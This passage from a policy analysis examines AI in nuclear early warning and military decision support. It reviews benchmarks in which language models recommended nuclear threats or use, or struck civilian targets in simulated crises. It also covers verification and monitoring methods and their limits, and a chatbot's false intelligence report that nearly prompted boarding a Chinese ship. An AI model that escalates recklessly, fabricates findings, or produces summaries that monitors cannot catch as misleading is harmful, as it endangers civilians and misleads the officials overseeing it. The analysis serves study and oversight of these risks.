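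Many of these methods are still proposals, and nobody has validated them in military command. Some of the evidence can come only from systems already in use, so officials have to keep revisiting the decision to field an agent. That is hard to accept for nuclear warning, where a fault might first appear during a crisis. The paper sets out no claims for supervision, which depends on research about the human operators.

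### Simulated crises

One of the eight assumptions, that repeated trials give stable results, is fairly easy to test on language models. Researchers describe an invented crisis to a model, ask more than once what it would do, and compare the answers.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models of the GPT-4 generation act for eight invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most of the models escalated, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are long out of date, but other researchers have adapted the study's design.

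In 2026 the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear states in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them. Threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew. Models played both leaders, so the results are little evidence of what happens when a model advises a person who can ignore it.

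Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used a version of Rivera's design to examine legal risk. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilian targets. Each simulation had six invented nations, all run by the same model, in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, every nation picked three actions from a menu of 30, which included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East:

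| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth |

Each simulation contains 252 actions, and even Llama chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them. A single such strike would still be serious, and all three models made some. The region made no clear difference. With only 30 runs each, the difference in the number of strikes was statistically reliable only between Llama and Gemini.

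Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station, an expected number of civilian deaths based on three past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures can be used to compare models but not to predict casualties, since a strike on a station would count the same at midnight as at rush hour.

The largest of these tests is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also supplies language models for military planning. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added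 sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. ERNIE recommended a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

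The answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question:

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

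The first column makes the models look more erratic than they are. A model that picks the same option 85% of the time gives five identical answers only 44% of the time, because 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. The researchers also shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that makes answers fairly random. The last column is more worrying because, on almost a quarter of the prompts, whether a leader was advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons would have depended on which run the staff used.

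A developer could reduce the randomness in a model's output to get the same answer more often. That would hide the instability without improving the advice, since a model that assigned similar probabilities to two options would then give the same one every time.

### What simulated crises can and can't establish

Results like these depend heavily on the prompt. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of their answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points, but these sentences had a statistically clear effect on only three of the eight models. The difference between countries may not be a fault, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned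 its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

A rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Staff officers will write prompts in a hurry and in their own words, so a military needs to know how much the wording matters. It would also have to repeat the test with its own instructions and documents, because these can change a model's behaviour.

Making models choose from a fixed list of answers distorts the results somewhat. When *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* added "none of the above" to a sample of scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and proposed an alternative. Reviewers found that most of the alternatives across the whole check resembled a listed option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original list also had no option to ask for more information before recommending anything, which is often the best advice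 in a real crisis.

A bigger gap is that nobody has put the benchmark's questions to human advisers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 20% of its answers is more reckless or more cautious than a typical general. The benchmark does cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. People might also change their answers if asked the same question on five different days, though probably not as often on whether to threaten nuclear war.

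The models are also out of date. OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026, and GPT-4o, which Drinkall used, is older still. Newer models may be steadier. The results therefore don't justify rejecting language models in general, but buyers have reason to run the test on every new version instead of relying on the maker's reputation. Reputation would also be a poor guide because behaviour in one area did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

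Rerunning simulated crises cannot show whether a model's advice is right, because the scenarios have no correct answers and there have been too few real nuclear crises to supply them. Simulations can expose a tendency, such as a readiness to make threats, or an instability, and both are useful for ruling a model out. A buyer does not need to know which option was best to reject a model that switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options on the same facts. Passing such tests is much weaker evidence in a model's favor. Gemini, for example, was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often.

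### The Pentagon's test office

Someone has to have the time and knowledge to run these tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
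|---|---|---|---|
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All other posts | 65 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Senator Warren's letter, also citing GAO, gives the office's starting number of posts as 126. On either count, the office lost most of its posts and then regained a few. The space and strategic group, presumably the one whose work is closest to nuclear warning, fell to three posts before recovering to nine.

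The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, because the order had ended support from the contractor that managed it.

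Oversight of fast-track purchases is particularly limited. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these purchases, but by February 2026 it was covering 15 of roughly 110. Software that changes every few months is well suited to fast-track purchasing, so an AI tool could reach commanders without the office ever examining it.

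The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate defence bill would give the same office new duties in testing military AI. The cut was apparently still undecided on 15 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a defence spending bill for that year in draft.

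Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts save money. Hegseth's order put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Warren and her colleagues reply that the 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. They also say that a year after making the cuts, the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify them.

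Outsiders now find it harder to judge the testing. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said was to strengthen operational security. In mid-August the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the server without any links to them, and published copies. Test results for a nuclear warning system would mostly be secret anyway, so the public has to rely on the office and on the members of Congress who can read its classified reports.

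## Proofs, run-time limits, independent sensors and certification

Testers who try a model on a sample of inputs learn little about how it handles the others. Engineers can sometimes prove that the model behaves well on every input in a defined range. Where they can't, they can design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer from the model does less damage.

### Proving that a label is stable

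Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For neural networks, researchers most often study local robustness, which means that the network gives every input within a distance ε of x the same class as x. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If ε is one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, each number can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, so there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of the photograph. A proof of local robustness covers all of them, which is far more than anyone could test.

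An invented detector shows how such a proof works. It compares the brightness of a spot with that of its background, and labels the spot "missile" if this margin is positive:

margin = 2 × spot − background − 3

If the spot reads 5 and the background 4, the margin is 3. If each reading can be wrong by up to ε, the worst case is a dimmer spot against a brighter background:

2(5 − ε) − (4 + ε) − 3 = 3 − 3ε

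This is positive for every ε below 1, so no error smaller than 1 in either reading can change the label.

Real networks chain many such formulas together, which makes the worst case harder to find. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two readings between −1 and 1. The network adds the readings, separately subtracts the second from the first, and adds the two results. The answer is always twice the first reading, so it lies between −2 and 2. A quick method that tracks the range of each step separately puts it between −4 and 4, because it ignores that both steps use the same readings. Such a method never proves anything false, but its ranges are often too wide to prove anything. More thorough methods split the inputs into ever smaller regions until they reach an answer, but in the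 worst case the time they take grows exponentially with the size of the network.

An annual competition gives an idea of the sizes that the tools can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list these networks among others:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a defined type of encounter |
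| Small transformers that classify images | 68,000–76,000 | The label is stable when each pixel changes by one step |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | The label is stable under slight changes to the image |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | The label is stable when anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

The tools did not succeed in every case. Memory limits how large a network they can analyse, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics processors, and in June 2026 they reported a complete proof for a case involving the larger CIFAR-100 network. By mid-2026 researchers could obtain complete proofs for image classifiers with a few million parameters, and were attempting them for one with 138 million. Even a very small language model has about a billion parameters. Language models are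 also transformers, and the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly.

Proofs about language models are difficult because of the number of possible inputs as well as the models' size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive 10⁵⁰ different inputs that are only ten pieces long. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a proof is practical only if a compact rule describes the allowed inputs, as it would for messages in a fixed format. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) adds that existing guarantees for large language models cover the software around the model, a typical range of prompts or a record of the model's actions, but not the model's own worst case.

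The verification tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave wrong or unsupported answers. One that relies on sampling gave 55, and the other two gave five and two. The winning tool gave none. The organisers also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof about a network's mathematical description may therefore not hold exactly when the network runs on a warning centre's hardware.

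### Why nobody can specify "an attack is being prepared"

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) stresses that engineers can prove only what they can state in mathematics. They can state properties of the aircraft networks this way because the networks have just five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. For example, they can write each part of this property as a range of numbers: if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict.

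"An attack is being prepared" doesn't correspond to any range of inputs, because a large exercise can produce exactly the same data as preparations for an attack. The difference lies in what the adversary's leaders have decided, which is not in the data. Even if someone wrote a specification that required a model to tell the two apart, no model could meet it.

Engineers could still prove weaker properties. Some networks in the competition have to be monotonic, meaning for example that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Engineers could require a small forecasting model to follow a similar rule, such as never lowering its estimate of the likelihood of an attack when more missile launchers leave their bases. Proving that the model follows this rule would rule out one kind of absurd answer but would not show that the estimate was right.

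Proofs are partly useful for detection. A proof of local robustness would let a crew rule out slight sensor noise as the cause of the label "missile". But if the network has misclassified sunlit cloud as a rocket flame, the proof only shows that it would make the same error on every slightly altered version of the image.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee than a proof but works with models of any size. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

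Developers start with, say, 99 past cases that they kept out of training and whose correct labels they know. For each case they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label. They then take the 95th smallest score, which might be 0.88. For a new object, the set includes every label with an error score of 0.88 or less, which means a probability of at least 12%. If the model gives 70% to missile, 20% to aircraft and 10% to cloud, the crew sees "missile or aircraft".

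If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right label. This is true even of a bad model, though its sets are large and don't narrow down the possibilities much.

The guarantee depends on past and future cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Routine test launches from familiar sites nearly meet this condition. A surprise attack violates it because the adversary chooses the timing, missiles and decoys to make the attack look unlike earlier cases.

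The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If one case in 10,000 is an attack, the sets could omit "attack" every time one happened and still contain the right answer 99.99% of the time. Developers can set a separate 95% guarantee for attacks, but they would need at least 19 recorded attacks to calculate it. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including "attack" in every set. There are no recordings of nuclear missile attacks, so a crew would always see "attack" listed as a possibility.

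Conformal prediction is more useful for finding things. An analyst looking for a missile launcher could get a list of five woods that contains the right one 95% of the time, as long as the crew hides it the same way as in the past.

### Limits while the system is running

Engineers can also accept that a model will sometimes be wrong and limit the effects of its errors. They add a component simple enough to check thoroughly, which bounds or overrides the model's output.

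One of the competition's networks steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Engineers could add a separate position sensor and a rule that applies the brakes if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. If the sensor, the rule and the brakes work, and the limit leaves enough room to stop, the aircraft stays on the taxiway whatever the network does, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network.

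This works because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. A missile warning system has no equivalent safe state, since suppressing an alarm could hide an attack and passing it on could start a war. A rule that the display may never show more missiles than the sensors have tracked would have stopped the false alarms of June 1980, when the sensors had tracked none. But if an attack had destroyed some of the sensors, the rule could hide real missiles. It would be safer for the software to show the crew both numbers and warn them when the numbers differ.

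Another kind of check detects unfamiliar inputs. The software measures how far a new signal is from the nearest examples in the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a set threshold. If a new missile with a cooler motor appeared, the crew would see "unfamiliar object" instead of a confident but meaningless probability. The model would be least useful in a novel attack, though flagging the input is still better than guessing. This check would not have caught the simulated attack of November 1979 if the model's training data had included similar simulations. Agahi suggests a related use of AI, detecting unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

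When the software flags a problem, the crew needs a fallback. One of Lin's conditions for using AI is that the rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails. For missile warning, that means running the older tracking software in parallel and having crews practise with it regularly, because they may no longer be able to use it properly after two years without practice. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, worried that people's skills would decline as they came to rely on machines. The workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), recommends investing in those skills.

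Run-time rules can also restrict AI agents. *Vertex-Softmax* names several monitors that check an agent's actions against explicit rules. Such a monitor could stop an agent from writing to the warning display, but not from writing a misleading summary, because no simple program can tell whether a summary is misleading.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds work on AI that engineers can check. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which Kaulen and colleagues list among their funders, combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. In a warning system, a network might identify objects while rules verified by engineers determined what to conclude from them. Another DARPA programme, AI Quantified, aims to find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do. Neither programme is specifically about nuclear warning. Both seem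 more promising for detection than for judging intent, because nobody can say what the rules for judging intent should be.

### Keeping AI out of one path

Checking a model requires data that the model has not processed, such as the direct sensor feeds that showed the alarms of June 1980 were false. A new system could keep such feeds by sending sensor data to crews on a separate line as well as to the AI.

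Nobody can read a satellite's raw stream of brightness values during a crisis, so conventional software would have to turn it into tracks first. The separation would also have to extend beyond the software, because two data feeds are not independent if they use the same network or get their updates from the same supplier. Wehsener and colleagues expect nuclear command systems to become more closely integrated with conventional ones, and point out that attackers often get in through contractors.

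Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the global risk programme at the Federation of American Scientists, has argued for a stricter separation in which AI would not count as one of the two confirmations that the United States requires.

Unlike a satellite or a radar, a model detects nothing itself. It only interprets what the sensors supply, so counting its judgement as a confirmation would count the same evidence twice. If models processed both sensors' data, they could also make the same mistakes with each, and a second sensor loses most of its value if even a small share of false alarms are common to both. In a paper included in the workshop report, Wolfsthal and his colleague Oliver Stephenson give accountability as another reason. Nuclear operations have always allowed people to trace decisions back to responsible officials, and Wolfsthal and Stephenson urge great caution about anything that would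 weaken this.

The case against the rule is that AI might make confirmation more reliable. Agahi describes software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. An article in War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that could provide compelling evidence that an alert was a false alarm, and so support restraint. According to Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further and recommended that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and "multi-sensor fusion", which would merge the data that Wolfsthal's rule would keep separate.

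The rule also needs a definition of AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report, the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres. A rule that excluded all AI would require rebuilding that system, so it makes more sense to apply the rule only to learned models.

Even if AI is used only to dismiss alarms, not to confirm them, an adversary could try to make a real attack look like a false alarm. A leader who feared this might ignore the software, or prepare to launch before it produced a result.

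A workable compromise would allow learned models in one path, such as the satellite data, and keep them out of the other all the way from the sensor to the screen. A fused assessment would never count as a confirmation. This arrangement could miss more attacks than one with AI in both paths. Suppose a path with AI detects 99% of attacks, a conventional one detects 95%, and their misses are independent. Requiring both to detect an attack would then catch about 94% of attacks, compared with 98% if both paths used AI. A state whose forces can survive a first strike can accept a few more missed warnings in exchange for fewer false confirmations, but a state that depends on launching before the warheads arrive may not.

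Other countries will face the same choice. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment that China now has several large warning radars as well as infrared satellites. The Pentagon believes they are meant to let China strike back before the first enemy warheads explode. China therefore has the sensors for two independent ways to detect an attack, and a reason to want them.

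### Nuclear surety and certification

The US military already has rules for preventing nuclear accidents and unauthorised use, a field that it calls nuclear surety. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes the principle behind them as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) sets out four standards:

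1. A weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of a competent authority.
3. Nobody may arm or launch one inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorised access, whether physically or digitally.

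This 2024 version updates standards that had not changed substantively since 1960 and ties them more closely to cybersecurity, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

Surety rules protect against weapons being used without a valid order, but they would not prevent a launch based on a false prediction. If a model produced a false warning of an attack and the president ordered a response, the order would come from a competent authority and the launch would comply with all four surety standards.

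Their logic could still be useful for warning systems. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) covers hands-on work with nuclear explosives. For every credible scenario that could lead to an unintended detonation, it requires one measure that would interrupt the scenario and a second, independent one in case the first fails. A similar rule could require two independent measures to stop every credible kind of false warning before it reached the president. But someone would have to list the scenarios first, and could easily miss one like the faulty chip of 1980.

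To certify software that controls a critical function of a nuclear weapon system, the US Air Force has a team independent of the developer examine it, in a process called nuclear safety cross-check analysis. In a conventional program, the team can look for instructions that could arm or launch a weapon when they shouldn't. A trained model consists of parameters rather than readable instructions, so the team could examine the software around it but could not check the model itself in the same way. Certification can at least limit approval to a specific version and require a new review of any change, which would prevent a supplier from quietly updating the model.

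It is unclear how far such rules apply to warning and decision support. An older Department of Defense manual leaves the safety of nuclear command and control to a separate directive, whose number marks it as secret. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI should be added.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes two proposals that would fill that gap. The first is a standard assessment of every proposed use, which would measure how often a model invents facts in realistic conditions, how operators use it when tired or distracted, and how well it withstands known attacks. The second would add DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that coordinates the US arsenal, because none of its current members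 specifically represents AI.

The other proposal, in a separate War on the Rocks article, borrows from the regulation of civil nuclear power. States would set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and assess whether their systems stayed below it. To do so, officials would have to spell out assumptions they can now leave vague. But engineers estimate such probabilities by combining the failure rates of individual parts, and nobody knows how often a learned model would err in a nuclear crisis. Officials could appear to meet the limit by choosing an optimistic error rate for the model.

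### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks at a country's whole nuclear weapons system instead of a single piece of software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, has long promoted such reviews. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic. Their purpose is to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Its *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that each state can carry one out without negotiating, so it doesn't have to wait for a treaty or reveal secrets to an adversary.

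This breadth suits AI, which can affect nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and warning systems. Reviewers could trace a language model's summary from an analyst to a presidential briefing and find that nobody along the way knew where it came from, which certifying individual programs would not reveal.

The organisation warns that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that testers can adequately test and validate the technology. The assumption about testing is the most doubtful, since testers can't validate a detector for a mass attack or a prediction of intent. The 1980 alarms had already shown, before modern AI, that systems might not behave as designed. Whether human judgement remains central depends on how people use a model's output.

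Reviewers who can't rely on these assumptions would have to look for the damage a wrong prediction could do, instead of checking whether the model meets its specification. They might feed a false prediction into an exercise to see how far it spreads and which independent source stops it. This would require expertise in both AI and nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

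A periodic review can also go out of date if a supplier updates the model a month later. Governments could require a new review after major changes, but they would first have to know where AI is in use.

### Which methods suit which predictions

| Approach | Detection | Location | Intent | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Can prove that slight noise doesn't change a label, in smaller networks | Can do the same for image classifiers | Can prove consistency, but not that an estimate is right | Can check fixed limits such as missile range, but not an adversary's response |
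| Conformal prediction | Works for routine launches, but not for a surprise attack | Works until the adversary changes how it hides | Has no comparable past cases | Has no outcomes for options that leaders didn't choose |
| Run-time limits | Can flag impossible tracks and unfamiliar signals | Can flag places that a launcher could not have reached in time | Can restrict where an estimate goes, but not correct it | Can block options that break explicit rules |
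| Independent channels | Radar can confirm or refute a satellite warning | Another sensor can check the place | Other sources can check the cited facts, but not the adversary's plan | Nothing to observe until leaders act |
| Surety rules and certification | Can control changes to the software, but not show that a label is right | Same | Same | Same |
| Fail-safe reviews | Can find faults that several parts of the warning chain share | Can find where location estimates enter nuclear plans | Can find unlabelled AI estimates in briefings | Can find options that nobody checked independently |

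## Human review as a check on AI outputs

No test or certificate can show that a particular warning of attack is right, so governments count on a person to review the model's output before anyone acts on it. The 2024 agreement on human control between the American and Chinese presidents is based on the same idea, but it sets no standard for what that person has to know or do.

Human review works as a check only if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones, and the strength of the check depends on how much more often. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of a model's correct warnings and 95% of its false ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a warning is correct by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the reviewer still approved 99% of the correct warnings but only 10% of the false ones, approval would multiply the odds by 9.9.

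### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need information that hasn't passed through the model, such as a separate radar feed for a missile warning, or the original intercept or photograph for an intelligence report.

Human reviewers need time to check an AI system's outputs. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members for bombing in Gaza. According to that reporting, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Some of the magazine's sources said that reviews took about 20 seconds per target. The Israeli military disputes this account. If it is right, reviewers should have rejected up to one target in ten, and 20 seconds was hardly enough time to identify the errors.

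A competent reviewer has to understand both the subject, including what an ordinary military exercise looks like, and the conditions in which the model tends to fail.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the AI's output, and someone has to decide in advance what happens after a rejection. This is harder for missile warning than for most other work, because the country may lose its silo-based missiles if a reviewer rejects a real alarm.

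A person with the authority to overrule a system is a poor safeguard without the time, information and training to judge its output. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace, and their training had not prepared them well for a misclassified friendly aircraft.

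### The Soviet alarm of 1983

The best-known case of successful review occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, who was supposed to notify his superiors of any attack, decided that the alarm was false.

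Petrov had some independent information, though not much at first. Soviet ground radar couldn't see over the horizon, so the lack of radar detections in the opening minutes was only weak evidence of a false alarm. The radar still showed nothing several minutes later, which was stronger evidence. Petrov also doubted the alarm because he thought five missiles were too few for a first strike and knew the system was new. Those reasons came from background knowledge rather than sensor data.

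Petrov had only minutes, enough time to wait for the radar but not to trace the fault to sunlight on high cloud. He did have relevant training, as an engineer. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

His authority is the least clear of the four. He could neither order a launch nor forbid one, and accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or reported nothing. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not recording the incident in the military diary and moved him to a less sensitive post. Other officers could have concluded that they would gain little by correctly identifying a false alarm.

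Petrov's reasoning didn't verify anything. An attack aimed only at the leaders in Moscow might have used a handful of missiles, and he later said he had thought the odds were about even. But his background knowledge could have made a large difference, as invented numbers show. Take the detector from the Bayes example, with its one false alarm in 10,000 days, and suppose the tension of that month had raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand:

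| What the officer takes into account | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| The detector's official error rates | 91% |
| A new system that really gives a false alarm one day in 100 | 9% |
| Also, five missiles are ten times likelier in a false alarm than in an attack | 1% |

If an AI system had combined the sources before Petrov saw them, it might have shown him only the 91%. He couldn't have corrected for an unreliable satellite without knowing how much that figure depended on it. The system might also have included intelligence on American intentions. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and KGB officers abroad were under orders to report alarming signs. Their reports would have raised the figure.

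Combining sources could also have prevented the alarm. Soviet engineers eventually fixed the fault through a kind of data fusion, comparing the satellites' data with data from another satellite in a different orbit. A model trained on sunlit clouds might also have recognised the pattern. So a fused system might well have produced fewer false alarms but left the duty officer less able to catch the ones that remained, which is another reason to keep the separate feeds available.

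### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was wrong and that an AI chatbot had produced the finding.

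Menon (2026) reports in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that the original intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about material related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

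The US military prepared to intercept a ship, according to CNN's text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said military planes were in the air. Officials looked more deeply into an analyst's report only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation stopped.

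At least five points offered a chance to catch the error:

| Stage | Check that could have worked | What apparently happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The analyst didn't notice the error |
| AI drafts the report | A label shows that AI produced the finding, and from what | The report looked like any other |
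| The report circulates | A second analyst, or the command in Hawaii, confirms the finding | Commanders treated it as accurate |
| Forces prepare to intercept | Planners ask for the underlying intelligence before take-off | Aircraft took off |
| Boarding is close | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error |

The last check worked because the officials met all four conditions. They could see the intelligence behind the report, they had enough time, they understood it, and they or their superiors could call off the boarding. A president considering launch under attack might have no time for such a check and little of the information it requires.

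The prediction was also easier to check than most in this field, because it concerned whether a particular object was in the ship's hold. Boarding the ship would have settled the matter, but it could also have led to a clash with China.

It is still unclear what prompted the officials to look. If a rule required them to examine the sources before any boarding, the military has a safeguard that works, though late, but if somebody just happened to be curious, the next false report might go undetected. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether it posed a threat. It is also not known which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. Keating adds that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with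 finding the error, but in the CNN passage that Slashdot quotes, officials found it in the analyst's report.

The whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported no immediate comment from Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and a boarding might equally have ended in a diplomatic protest. But the sources agree on the main events, and nothing in the sequence is technically surprising.

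The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI models to all three million of its civilian and military staff, at every level of classification.

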